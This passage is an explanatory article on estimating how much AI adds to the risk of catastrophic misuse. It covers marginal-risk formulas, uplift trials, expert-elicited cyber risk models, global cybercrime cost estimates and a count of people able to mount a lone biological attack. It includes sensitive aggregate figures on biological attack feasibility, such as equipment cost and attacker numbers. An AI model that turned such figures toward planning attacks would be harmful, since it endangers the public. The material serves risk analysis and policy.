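# Estimating how much AI adds to the risk of catastrophic misuse

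## What it means to estimate AI's added risk

Analysts who estimate how much AI adds to the risk of catastrophic misuse ask how much more likely a catastrophe becomes if an AI system helps people with a dangerous task. Misuse means deliberately using the system to do harm. The catastrophes in question are mostly large biological attacks and cyberattacks, and both kinds of attack predate today's AI. When an attacker has used a chatbot, analysts therefore can't attribute all the damage to the chatbot, because some of that damage, perhaps all of it, would have happened anyway.

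The usual remedy is to compare two worlds. In one, people have the AI capability in question. In the other they lack it but keep everything else: search engines, textbooks, colleagues. The risk in the world without the capability is the baseline, and what remains after subtracting it is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the AI capability − baseline

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to expected harm, which is the harm an event would do multiplied by its probability. It subtracts separately for each route an attack could take, then adds up the results. The expected harm on each route is the number of attempts multiplied by their chance of success and the damage per success.

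Uplift, a narrower term, means how much better a person performs a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. This comparison is easy to leave out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) criticises an early exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to see how far they could get in planning a biological attack. The organisers had no similar group working with the internet alone, so nobody could tell how much of the students' progress came from the chatbots.

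The estimate also depends on which baseline the analyst chooses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Someone deciding whether to release one more model might prefer a baseline that already includes last year's models. That baseline will usually give a smaller figure, and it changes with every release.

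### Ratio and difference

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 households, amateur electrical work starts a fire in 10 homes a year, a baseline risk of 0.1% per household. People then begin using an AI repair assistant, more of them attempt wiring they should have left alone, and the number of fires rises to 50 a year, or 0.5%. The risk has risen fivefold, or by 0.4 percentage points. Both figures are accurate, but a critic of the assistant will quote the first and its maker will quote the second.

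For a decision about the assistant, the difference is more useful than the ratio because it can be converted into a number of fires, in this case 40 more a year. At $50,000 a fire, the town loses an extra $2 million a year. The ratio alone isn't enough to calculate that loss, and a fivefold increase in a tiny risk may still leave the risk tiny. But the 0.4-point difference can also mislead, because it seems negligible until someone multiplies it by the number of households and the cost of a fire.

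In its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, the US Department of Homeland Security published only the relative sizes of the risks. It ranked threats by expected deaths, but first divided every figure by a constant so that the averages summed to one, and left the constant out of the report. Readers could learn that one threat was several times worse than another, but not how bad either was. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* concluded that this step "damages the results irreparably for purposes of decision making".

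Readers need both the relative and the absolute increase to understand an estimate of AI's added risk. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. A lone attacker here means one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means an outbreak with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti put the baseline at 0.15% a year and estimated that it would rise to 1.0% if future AI systems passed certain thresholds of laboratory and planning help and nobody took further precautions. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, or 0.85 percentage points.

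### Test scores, uplift and society's risk

Public discussion uses "AI risk" to mean three different quantities: a model's score on a test, the uplift the model gives a person, and the change it makes to society's risk. Developers can measure a score in an afternoon. Measuring uplift requires an experiment with human participants. Nobody can directly measure the change in society's risk, at least for attacks that have hardly ever happened, so analysts have to estimate it.

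Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the likelihood that the source does actual damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the *Queen Elizabeth*. A dangerous capability in a model is a hazard in this sense. Murray and colleagues object on similar grounds to the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies, which set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk that follows from it. In their view, a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, does not measure risk.

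Inferring uplift from a test score can go badly wrong. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting designed to measure practical knowledge. It also describes a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices attempt real laboratory tasks, some with a leading model from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Because so few people finished in either group, a trial of this size could miss a moderate effect, and newer models are far stronger than those of mid-2025. Still, the two results show that AI can score above most experts on a test without giving beginners any detectable help in the laboratory.

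Scores can also stop being informative. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer measure new model capabilities. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers expect to matter most in the real world.

The next step is to estimate how much uplift adds to society's risk. A person whom AI has made more capable still has to want to attack, find the money and a place to work, and avoid being stopped. In Righetti's scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who could do the technical work in a laboratory rises from about 1% to about 11%, but the yearly probability of an epidemic rises by less than one percentage point, because hardly any of those graduates would ever try. Developers admit that they cannot convert uplift into risk with confidence. When Anthropic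 released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons. When it released a later model in early 2026, the company was still unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world, Transformer reports.

### Expected deaths and credible intervals

Because a probability doesn't show how bad an event would be, analysts often give expected deaths, usually per year. This is the probability of the event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. Righetti's estimate rises from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 14,000, and he values the additional 12,000 at about $100 billion. These figures are averages over possible outcomes. At a probability of 1% a year, 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, and the remaining year could bring far more than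 14,000 deaths.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They wanted the whole curve, which gives the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. The objection is sound, and a government that could recover from ten small attacks but not from one enormous one has reason to look at the curve. Still, people who must compare an AI risk with the cost of preventing it need a common unit, and most recent researchers accept the loss of information. Anterola and colleagues, for example, base their thresholds for misuse on expected harm.

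A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the estimator may be. A 90% credible interval is the range in which the estimator puts the true value with 90% probability. Righetti's interval for the baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a factor of 70. With AI help, it runs from 0.15% to about 13%. The ratio between the two risks can be better known than either risk, because much of the uncertainty concerns things that are the same with or without AI, such as whether a released virus would spread. An estimator who sets that chance too high will overestimate both risks. So although the two ranges overlap a good deal, it doesn't follow that AI might make no difference.

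Intervals this wide come from having so few events to study. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which a person can hold about something that has never happened. Risk estimates for attacks of this kind are almost entirely probabilities in this sense, and they improve slowly with experience. If the true risk is 0.15% a year, the chance of ten years without an attack is about 98.5%. At 1.0% it is still about 90%, so a decade without an attack would hardly help anyone choose between the two figures. It would be stronger evidence against a risk of 13%, which gives only a one in four chance of such a decade. Murray and colleagues mean roughly this when they write that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound.

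### From reactors to openly released models

The method was first developed to assess machines such as nuclear reactors. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents that listed possible sequences of failures, with the probability of each and the number of deaths it would cause. Kaplan and Garrick used the study's curves when they reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The Department of Homeland Security credited this work on reactors as the basis of its 2006 bioterrorism assessment. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Willis, Morral and colleagues had advised the department to define terrorism risk consistently as expected annual consequences.

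Experts have argued for years over whether a method used to estimate the risk of equipment failure, such as a faulty valve, also works for terrorism, because terrorists choose whether and when to attack. Righetti, who reviews that argument, notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, came to vastly different conclusions with similar models. The advice in the literature is to keep the models simple, describe the threat in words as well as numbers, and collect estimates from experts who disagree.

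The phrase "marginal risk" entered AI policy through a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models or monitor their use, and some policy proposals would have restricted their release. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) identified the critical question as how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models or existing technology. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this question into a framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapting it from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily society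 could defend against it, and states the assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biosecurity, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that the studies might be right but did not by themselves establish that open models had made society less safe. The framework does not always favour release. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for faked sexual images of real people, against which they saw no good defence. They judged it to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

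The US government took up the idea within months. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) built its report on open models around marginal risk, counting only the risk that such models add beyond closed models, other technology and the open models already in circulation. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one, which people who use the concept sometimes forget. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) summarises the agency's recommendations, which were to monitor open models but not to mandate restrictions for now.

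Kapoor and colleagues listed what to find out but gave no numbers. They asked how much risk open release adds, whereas Righetti and Murray and colleagues ask how much AI adds, but the subtraction is the same. The later papers try to put numbers into that subtraction, though they don't always succeed. Anterola and colleagues produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a numerical threshold.

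### Two positions on the size of the increase

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the formula, but people disagree about its inputs, and most of all about why mass-casualty attacks have been so rare.

One position is that skill has been the main barrier and that AI removes it. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and feared that there might be many of them. On this view, the world has been safe because people who want to kill on a large scale seldom know how. The argument also relies on a forecast that AI systems will have the ability of Nobel Prize winners across many fields, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports Amodei expects within a year or two.

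Others argue that other barriers matter more than access to information. Peppin and colleagues argue that getting information is only an early step towards an attack, which also takes specialist training, equipment, materials and a working laboratory, so an attack may remain unlikely even if AI makes the information easy to get. Sceptics can also point out that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though many people already have the relevant skills. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that attention to AI alone may draw effort away from gaps in biosecurity that have nothing to do with AI.

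Both arguments have weaknesses. The PhDs show that skill does not create the wish to attack, but Amodei is worried about people who already have that wish, and they are unlikely to be found in doctoral programmes. Peppin and colleagues reviewed experiments on models that are now far out of date. Their point about the other steps still applies to newer models, but only if AI cannot help with those steps, and the capabilities Righetti considers include coaching in laboratory work and help with operational planning. Researchers still disagreed in May 2026. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about how European law should treat one AI tool for biology, cites Peppin and colleagues among the doubters and Brent and McKelvey among those who think it highly likely that AI will make attackers significantly more capable.

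The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to, because one tends to use ratios and the other absolute probabilities. AI could multiply a tiny risk several times and still leave it under 1% a year. Whether that increase is small depends on how many people would die, and Righetti estimates that a rise of 0.85 percentage points amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year. So even if an attack is unlikely, a sceptic who calls the increase negligible still has to show that very few people both want to carry one out and lack only what AI can supply.

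## Breaking an attack into factors, with cyberattacks as the example

Few people could say offhand how much harm ransomware will do next year. It is easier to estimate how many attacks criminals will attempt, how often an attempt succeeds and what a success costs the victim, and then to multiply:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Analysts do this for each type of attack, with and without the AI capability, and add up the differences. For a single type, the added harm is

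added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H the average harm of a success. The subscript 0 marks the world without the AI capability and 1 the world with it. AI could raise any of the three. It might bring in new attackers, make each attempt likelier to work, or help attackers find victims with more to lose.

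Anterola and colleagues, for example, assume 50,000 attempts a year at ransomware attacks and similar break-ins against large companies. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.) They also assume that half of the attempts succeed and that each success costs $4 million on average, so the expected harm is $100 billion a year.

Leaving out a probability has the same effect as setting it at 100%, which can make an estimate far too high. In 2018 the RAND Corporation published three models of the global cost of cyber risk, two of which gave figures of $799 billion and $10.1 trillion a year. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Global Cybercrime Damages* that neither of these two models includes the probability that an attack takes place. They add up what the world would lose if attackers succeeded against everything exposed to them, and the larger one counts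 every asset as exposed, including cornfields. RAND did not mean either figure as an estimate of actual losses, but people often cite them that way.

### Stages and alternative routes

Most attacks have several stages, and an attacker who fails at any stage fails altogether. The probability of success is therefore itself the product of the probabilities of success at each stage. Anterola and colleagues illustrate this with a company break-in that has seven uncertain stages. The attacker has at least a 50% chance at every stage and a 90% chance at the easiest, yet completes all seven only about 8% of the time.

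Multiplying the probabilities for each stage is exact even when the stages are related, as long as each probability is for an attacker who has already passed the earlier stages. The result is wrong if an estimator instead pictures an average attacker at every stage, because those who pass the early stages are probably better than average.

Alternative routes need a different rule. If an attacker can try several ways past the same stage, the stage stops the attack only when all of them fail. For two routes that fail independently, the chance of getting past is

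P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

so two routes that each work 30% of the time give a 51% chance together. Sometimes trying one route rules out the other, for instance because using both would risk exposure. An attacker who has to pick one of these two routes has only a 30% chance. Murray and colleagues use both rules in their models. An analyst who treats a stage with several routes as if it had only one will underestimate the attacker's chances.

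### What a limiting factor does

A limiting factor is a condition an attack needs, such as money or intent, whose scarcity keeps the total risk low. When risk is estimated by multiplying the factors together, if AI doubles one of the other factors, the total risk still doubles, although the scarce factor keeps the absolute increase small.

If two people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack does $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 10%, the expected harm rises to $200 million. If 2,000 people a year attempted the same attack, AI would raise the expected harm from $20 billion to $200 billion. AI multiplies the risk by ten in both cases, but it adds $180 million a year in the first and $180 billion in the second, because the second has a thousand times as many attackers.

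If AI doubles the chance of passing one stage of an attack, it doubles the chance of completing the attack, however unlikely the other stages are. People overlook this when they argue about bottlenecks. Anterola and colleagues write that even very large AI help at stages that mainly take information may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. They are correct if "substantially" refers to the difference in probability rather than the ratio. Someone who argues that the added risk is small because a factor is scarce therefore has to say how scarce it is, since "few people would try" is compatible with both a negligible increase and a serious one.

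In practice the ratio is often smaller than AI's effect on a single factor would suggest. One reason is that the total is a sum over many groups of attackers, and AI may help only some of them. If the helped group causes a share s of the baseline harm, and AI multiplies the harm from that group by k, then

overall ratio = 1 + s × (k − 1)

A tenfold gain for a group that causes 5% of the harm raises the total harm by 45%. If the group rarely attacks and causes only 0.5% of the harm, the same gain raises the total by 4.5%. The same arithmetic applies to Righetti's model of lone attackers, which has six factors.

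A success rate also can't exceed 100%, so AI can at most double a rate of 50% and can raise a rate of 85% by less than a fifth. Murray and colleagues therefore save their experts work by not asking how AI would change any probability that already exceeds 85% without it.

The formula for the overall ratio needs care when a group causes little harm today, because an analyst can't tell from past harm alone why the harm is low. If the group's members rarely want to attack, making them more capable changes little. But if many want to attack and nearly all of them fail, k could be in the hundreds even though s is tiny, and the group could come to dominate the total.

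These calculations assume that AI changes one factor while the others stay fixed, but a change in one may also change another. A higher success rate (P) makes crime more profitable, which could draw in more criminals and so raise N as well.

### From benchmark scores to factors

Murray and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, turned the factor equation into a six-step method. The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining a kind of attacker, target and attack. Their cyber categories allow 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps only a few that are plausible, common in the past or likely to change with AI.

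The analyst next writes out the factors for each scenario. Murray and colleagues use four instead of three, because they split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year. AI might affect these differently, by drawing newcomers into crime or by letting experienced criminals work faster. The analyst also divides the attack into stages and must decide how many to use. Experts find small, well-defined stages easier to judge. But a finer breakdown leaves out more of the ways an attack could go, which an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for without noticing.

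In the third step, the analyst estimates the baseline value of every factor, mostly from past incidents and crime statistics, and asks a specialist to check the result. To test this check, the authors falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them. The specialist objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but it is some evidence that the check works, because he could easily have accepted the false numbers.

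In the fourth step, the analyst picks a substitute measure for each factor, in practice a benchmark, because there is hardly any data on how often AI-assisted attackers succeed. The benchmark should have tasks that resemble the relevant stage of the attack and that the best AI systems cannot yet complete. The analyst ranks the tasks by difficulty and selects about five.

In the fifth step, experts estimate what the factor's value would be if each selected task were the hardest an AI system could reliably solve and attackers had full access to that system. They answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them. The answers are used to draw a curve that relates benchmark scores to the factor, for example the hardest puzzle solved to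 the chance of getting past a given stage. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can read the new values off the curve without consulting the experts again.

Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each repetition uses a single expert's figures, so it doesn't mix one expert's pessimism about one factor with another's optimism about the next. The output is a range of possible annual losses.

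The fifth step is the weak point because nobody has measured how a benchmark score relates to, say, the number of people who take up ransomware, so the curve is based on expert opinion. The method makes that opinion explicit, so critics can dispute it one factor at a time.

### Nine cyber models

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It estimates the yearly losses in each scenario with no useful AI, with the best AI available in October 2025, and with a hypothetical system that could solve everything in two benchmarks. One, Cybench, consists of 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking contests, and the best system considered solved 55% of them. The other, BountyBench, uses 40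 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them, and the best score was 12.5%.

With the AI of October 2025, estimated losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and they rose most for amateur phishing. They were significantly higher still with the hypothetical system. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. An increase spread over several factors is easy to underrate because the gains multiply. If AI raised each of the four factors by only 20%, the total would roughly double.

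In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated losses fell. This was partly because the estimators expected the AI tools of the time to slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But the authors also found a statistical cause. The estimators often replaced the lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average even where they thought AI made little difference. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI hindered attackers.

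Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. Of the 43 specialists approached, nine agreed to take part, and each had to supply 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the only estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors together made the gap much wider, and in places the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

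The eight simulated models may be too low, as the paper acknowledges, but the human estimates aren't a reliable standard for judging them. The nine experts disagreed widely about quantities, and more so as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert, asked how much AI would raise a factor, gave a figure only a third of the baseline.

The models also assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and gets past any safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. All three assumptions push the estimates up. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) would first question the assumption that attackers make full use of AI, because they argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment has to examine whether attackers actually adopt AI, as well as what the AI can do. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, even though phishing, which showed the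 largest increase, depends on it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful. The numbers are also dated. Anterola and colleagues report that the best systems solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, and they rejected the benchmark as an indicator for that reason. On Cybench, at least, these systems nearly match the hypothetical system in the 2025 risk models.

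### A baseline of about $500 billion

To estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime, we first need to know how much cybercrime already costs. Published estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 of them and made their own estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This total includes roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, another $200 billion in losses and repairs from attacks on businesses and public bodies, and $100 billion in spending on prevention. It excludes harms that are harder to price, such as stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

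The business figure combines survey data with a good deal of judgement. In a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% reported a breach or attack in the previous year, and 16% of those had suffered some harm from it. For the harmed businesses, the worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 per business across all businesses, harmed or not. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents in the same year and multiply by the 1.4 million British businesses that have employees. They then scale up by 1.8 to include the public sector and by 32 to cover the world, assuming that losses are proportional to economic output. They acknowledge that the tripling is a guess, and the survey's publishers warn against extrapolating from its cost figures.

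The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey that asked about 10,000 American adults about six kinds of crime. To extend it to all cybercrime against individuals, the authors assume that these six kinds make up about 30% of it. They also calculate that this share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Dividing by 14% instead would have more than doubled the estimated losses of individuals and brought the total close to the top of the interval.

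The interval for cybercrime is wide, spanning a factor of ten, but the equivalent range for Righetti's estimate of epidemics caused by lone attackers spans a factor of 70. The cybercrime interval is narrower because researchers can ask victims what happened to them.

They can't observe AI's contribution in the same way. If the baseline is $500 billion, a 20% rise adds $100 billion a year, a 2% rise adds $10 billion and a 0.2% rise adds $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the totals are too uncertain for anyone to detect such gradual increases. A survey repeated every year might do somewhat better, since many of its errors would recur and cancel out when years are compared, but how people define and report cybercrime also changes. Lukosiute and colleagues also suggest looking for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software or changes in whom fraud operations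 hire. For now, crime statistics could refute a prediction that AI will increase losses tenfold, but not a prediction that it will increase them by 10%.

### How the threshold paper adds $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion figure in their July 2026 paper to estimate the harm that one highly capable model could add. Their reference point is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, in five tiers of attacker skill. For each type they then count only the attempts that AI adds:

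added harm = extra attempts × success rate of the extra attempts × harm per success

The table groups their ten types by tier. It gives the extra attempts as a percentage of existing ones.

| Attacker tier | Baseline harm a year | Extra attempts | Success rate of existing attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low skill, high volume) | $120 billion | 15–20% | 10% | 12% | $26.4 billion |
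| 2 | $140 billion | 10–15% | 17–20% | 20–30% | $23.3 billion |
| 3 | $150 billion | 10% | 50% | 60% | $18.0 billion |
| 4 | $60 billion | 5% | 10–20% | 1% | $0.2 billion |
| 5 (nation-state level) | $30 billion | 2% | 10% | 0.1–0.2% | under $0.1 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | | $67.9 billion |

In the two highest tiers, the extra attempts succeed less often than the existing ones. The assumption is that AI draws less skilled people into difficult attacks and that most of them fail.

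Only two of these inputs come from measurement: the $500 billion, roughly, and the 60% in the third tier. The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The rest are assumptions, as the authors acknowledge. They chose the number of attempts, the baseline success rates and the harm per success so that the rows would add up to $500 billion. They also chose how many attempts AI would add. A fifth of the $500 billion is spending on prevention, but the table counts it as harm from successful attacks.

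Even the measured 60% is uncertain, because it comes from a simulated network and may not hold for a real company. The paper's seven-stage calculation estimates the same quantity at about 8%, and the paper describes the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8% instead of 60% would reduce the third tier's $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Counting only extra attempts, by contrast, lowers the estimate, because it assumes that AI doesn't help with the attempts criminals would have made anyway. If AI also raised the success rate of the 50,000 attempts at ransomware and similar break-ins against large companies from 50% to 60%, those attempts would cause another $20 billion of harm, which is more than the estimate for the entire third tier.

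The total also depends surprisingly little on what the model can do. For a model that never completed the simulated attack, the same calculation still gives $49.9 billion. Nearly all of that comes from the two lowest tiers, where the result depends on the authors' assumptions about extra attempts. Going from a model that always fails the test to one that passes six times in ten therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the total.

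The calculation also gives defenders no benefit from AI, although they can use it to find and repair flaws or to filter out fraud. In the paper's attempt to bound this omission, the total falls to $43.1 billion if better defences cancel half of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, and to $18.25 billion if they cancel all of it. The estimate also scales with the baseline, from $13.6 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year to $135.8 billion if it costs $1 trillion. These figures assume that anyone can use the model through a public service. For a model that anyone can download, the paper doubles them, again based on its authors' judgement.

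The calculation is useful mainly for finding out which inputs matter. The $67.9 billion itself could be several times too high or too low.

### Why other limits bind less in cybercrime

An increase of $67.9 billion is only about 14% of the baseline. Righetti's estimate for lone biological attackers rises nearly sevenfold, and he values the added deaths at about $100 billion a year. The two calculations differ too much for a close comparison, but they show that a small percentage increase on a large baseline can cost about as much as a large percentage increase on a tiny one.

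Cybercrime has a large baseline because many people are already willing to commit it, usually for money, and they try often. Lukosiute and colleagues roughly estimate that British businesses that noticed any attacks experienced about 20 a year. Attackers also face fewer physical obstacles than someone who needs a laboratory. AI's help therefore applies to a very large number of attempts. In Anterola and colleagues' figures for phishing, a 20% increase means 16 million more attempts a year. Only 12% of them succeed, but at $10,000 each they do $19.2 billion of damage. Events like these make up most of the annual cost of cybercrime, which Lukosiute and colleagues note is at least ten times the cost of any single incident on record.

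A cyberattack can still have a limiting factor, and sometimes AI could remove it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers, and especially those that destroy or lock up data. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Then security improved, and the necessary tools became so hard to develop that states have carried out the major attacks of recent years. In 2017, someone leaked such tools from the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. By the paper's estimates, WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

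The leak is good evidence that capability was the scarce factor, but weaker evidence about how many private hackers would use the same capability today, because governments have blamed states for both attacks. Halstead and Righetti think that many would, and the earlier history supports them. They consider an AI system, released without safeguards, that enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build such tools with three months of full-time work. They estimate that it would raise expected damage from the first major worm of the year by roughly $1–10 billion, and that the overall risk would be about three to five times the baseline. These estimates draw on a survey conducted before Mythos appeared, with only 17 to 21 respondents in each round.

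None of the very largest cyberattacks has been observed, so surveys of victims can't supply a yearly rate for them. An analyst has to estimate how many people could carry out such an attack and how many of them would try. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on the US power grid, which defines a catastrophic attack as one that causes a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be some 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

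## Counting who could carry out an attack: money, laboratories and skill

Surveys of victims can't supply a yearly rate for lone biological attacks either, so Righetti begins with everyone who might have the means to attack and narrows the number down:

people who could attack = people who could afford to try × laboratory success rate × operational success rate

The laboratory success rate is the share of people who could complete the technical work in a functioning laboratory if nobody interfered. The operational success rate is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid being stopped. The resulting count covers only ability, and nearly everyone in it would never hurt anybody. A later step accounts for the share who would ever try.

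Because skill varies so much, Righetti does the calculation separately for three groups. About 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for an attempt. Another 20 million have enough money and a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The third group is about 200 million people who have enough money but neither qualification.

### From American degrees to a world total

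These totals start from American records, which are the most detailed. Universities in the United States award about 2,600 relevant doctorates and 435,000 science degrees a year. The working-age population spans about 45 graduating classes, but Righetti counts fewer, because the older classes were smaller and some of their members' skills are out of date. That leaves the equivalent of 16 classes of doctorates and 25 of bachelor's degrees. He assumes that 60% of these people could afford an attempt, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the world:

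2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 87,000 people with doctorates

435,000 × 25 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 23 million people with science degrees

He settled on 150,000 for the doctorates after comparing his result with unpublished estimates. His figure for everyone else is cruder. He assumes 4 million Americans in each year's class, roughly twice the number who earn a bachelor's degree of any kind.

The size of the expert group depends on who counts as an expert. In 2022 the biologist Kevin Esvelt told the US Congress that the country trains at least 500 suitable people a year, about a fifth of Righetti's number. Esvelt was counting people who, in his view, already had the skills. Righetti includes people who could learn them with practice, and so gives the group a lower success rate. An analyst who used Righetti's head count but assumed, as Esvelt did of his smaller group, that everyone in it already had the skills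 would greatly overestimate the number of capable people.

### The wealth filter

Righetti assumes that attackers would have to buy their equipment, because they would need it for months. Experts disagree about the cost, but his best guess is about $30,000, with a 90% credible interval from $10,000 to $100,000. American data on net worth suggest that about 75% of individuals have more than $10,000 and about 50% have more than $100,000, so he estimates that about 60% could afford an attempt.

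He then adjusts the share for wealth and age. Graduates are richer than average, which on its own would raise the share to 70%. The graduates in his count are also fairly young, but terrorists tend to be younger still, which on its own would lower it to 45%. He gives the youth of terrorists only half weight because two of the best-known educated Americans linked to lone attacks were not young. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", carried out his attacks between the ages of 35 and 55, and Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 letter attacks, was 55 at the time.

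After these corrections, the appendix to Righetti's report gives a best guess of 53% for both groups of graduates, with an interval from 2% to 85%. His main table gives a similar best guess of 60%, but the lower end of its interval is ten times higher, at 20%, with the same upper end. For people without a science degree, the appendix gives 45% and the main table 30%. Net worth is also a poor measure of how much money someone can spend, since some people can't sell what they own and others can borrow.

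The published range for science graduates, 10 to 40 million, is probably too narrow. It spans a factor of four, but in the main table the wealth filter alone changes the estimate by slightly more than that, and uncertainty in the other inputs would widen the range further.

Wealth matters more when Righetti extends the American figures to the world. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, but he multiplies its figures by only 3.5 because degrees and money are much scarcer in most other countries. The multiplier depends heavily on China and India. In a count of science graduates in eleven leading countries, the total is 11 times the American number, but only 3.6 times if China and India are excluded. If most Chinese and Indian graduates could afford the equipment, his figure for science graduates would need to be about three times higher.

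In the United States, by contrast, 60% of graduates already pass the money filter, so free equipment would raise their number by only two-thirds. Righetti leaves this filter unchanged in his AI scenario, though he notes that AI might lower the cost of an attempt.

### Programmes with far more money

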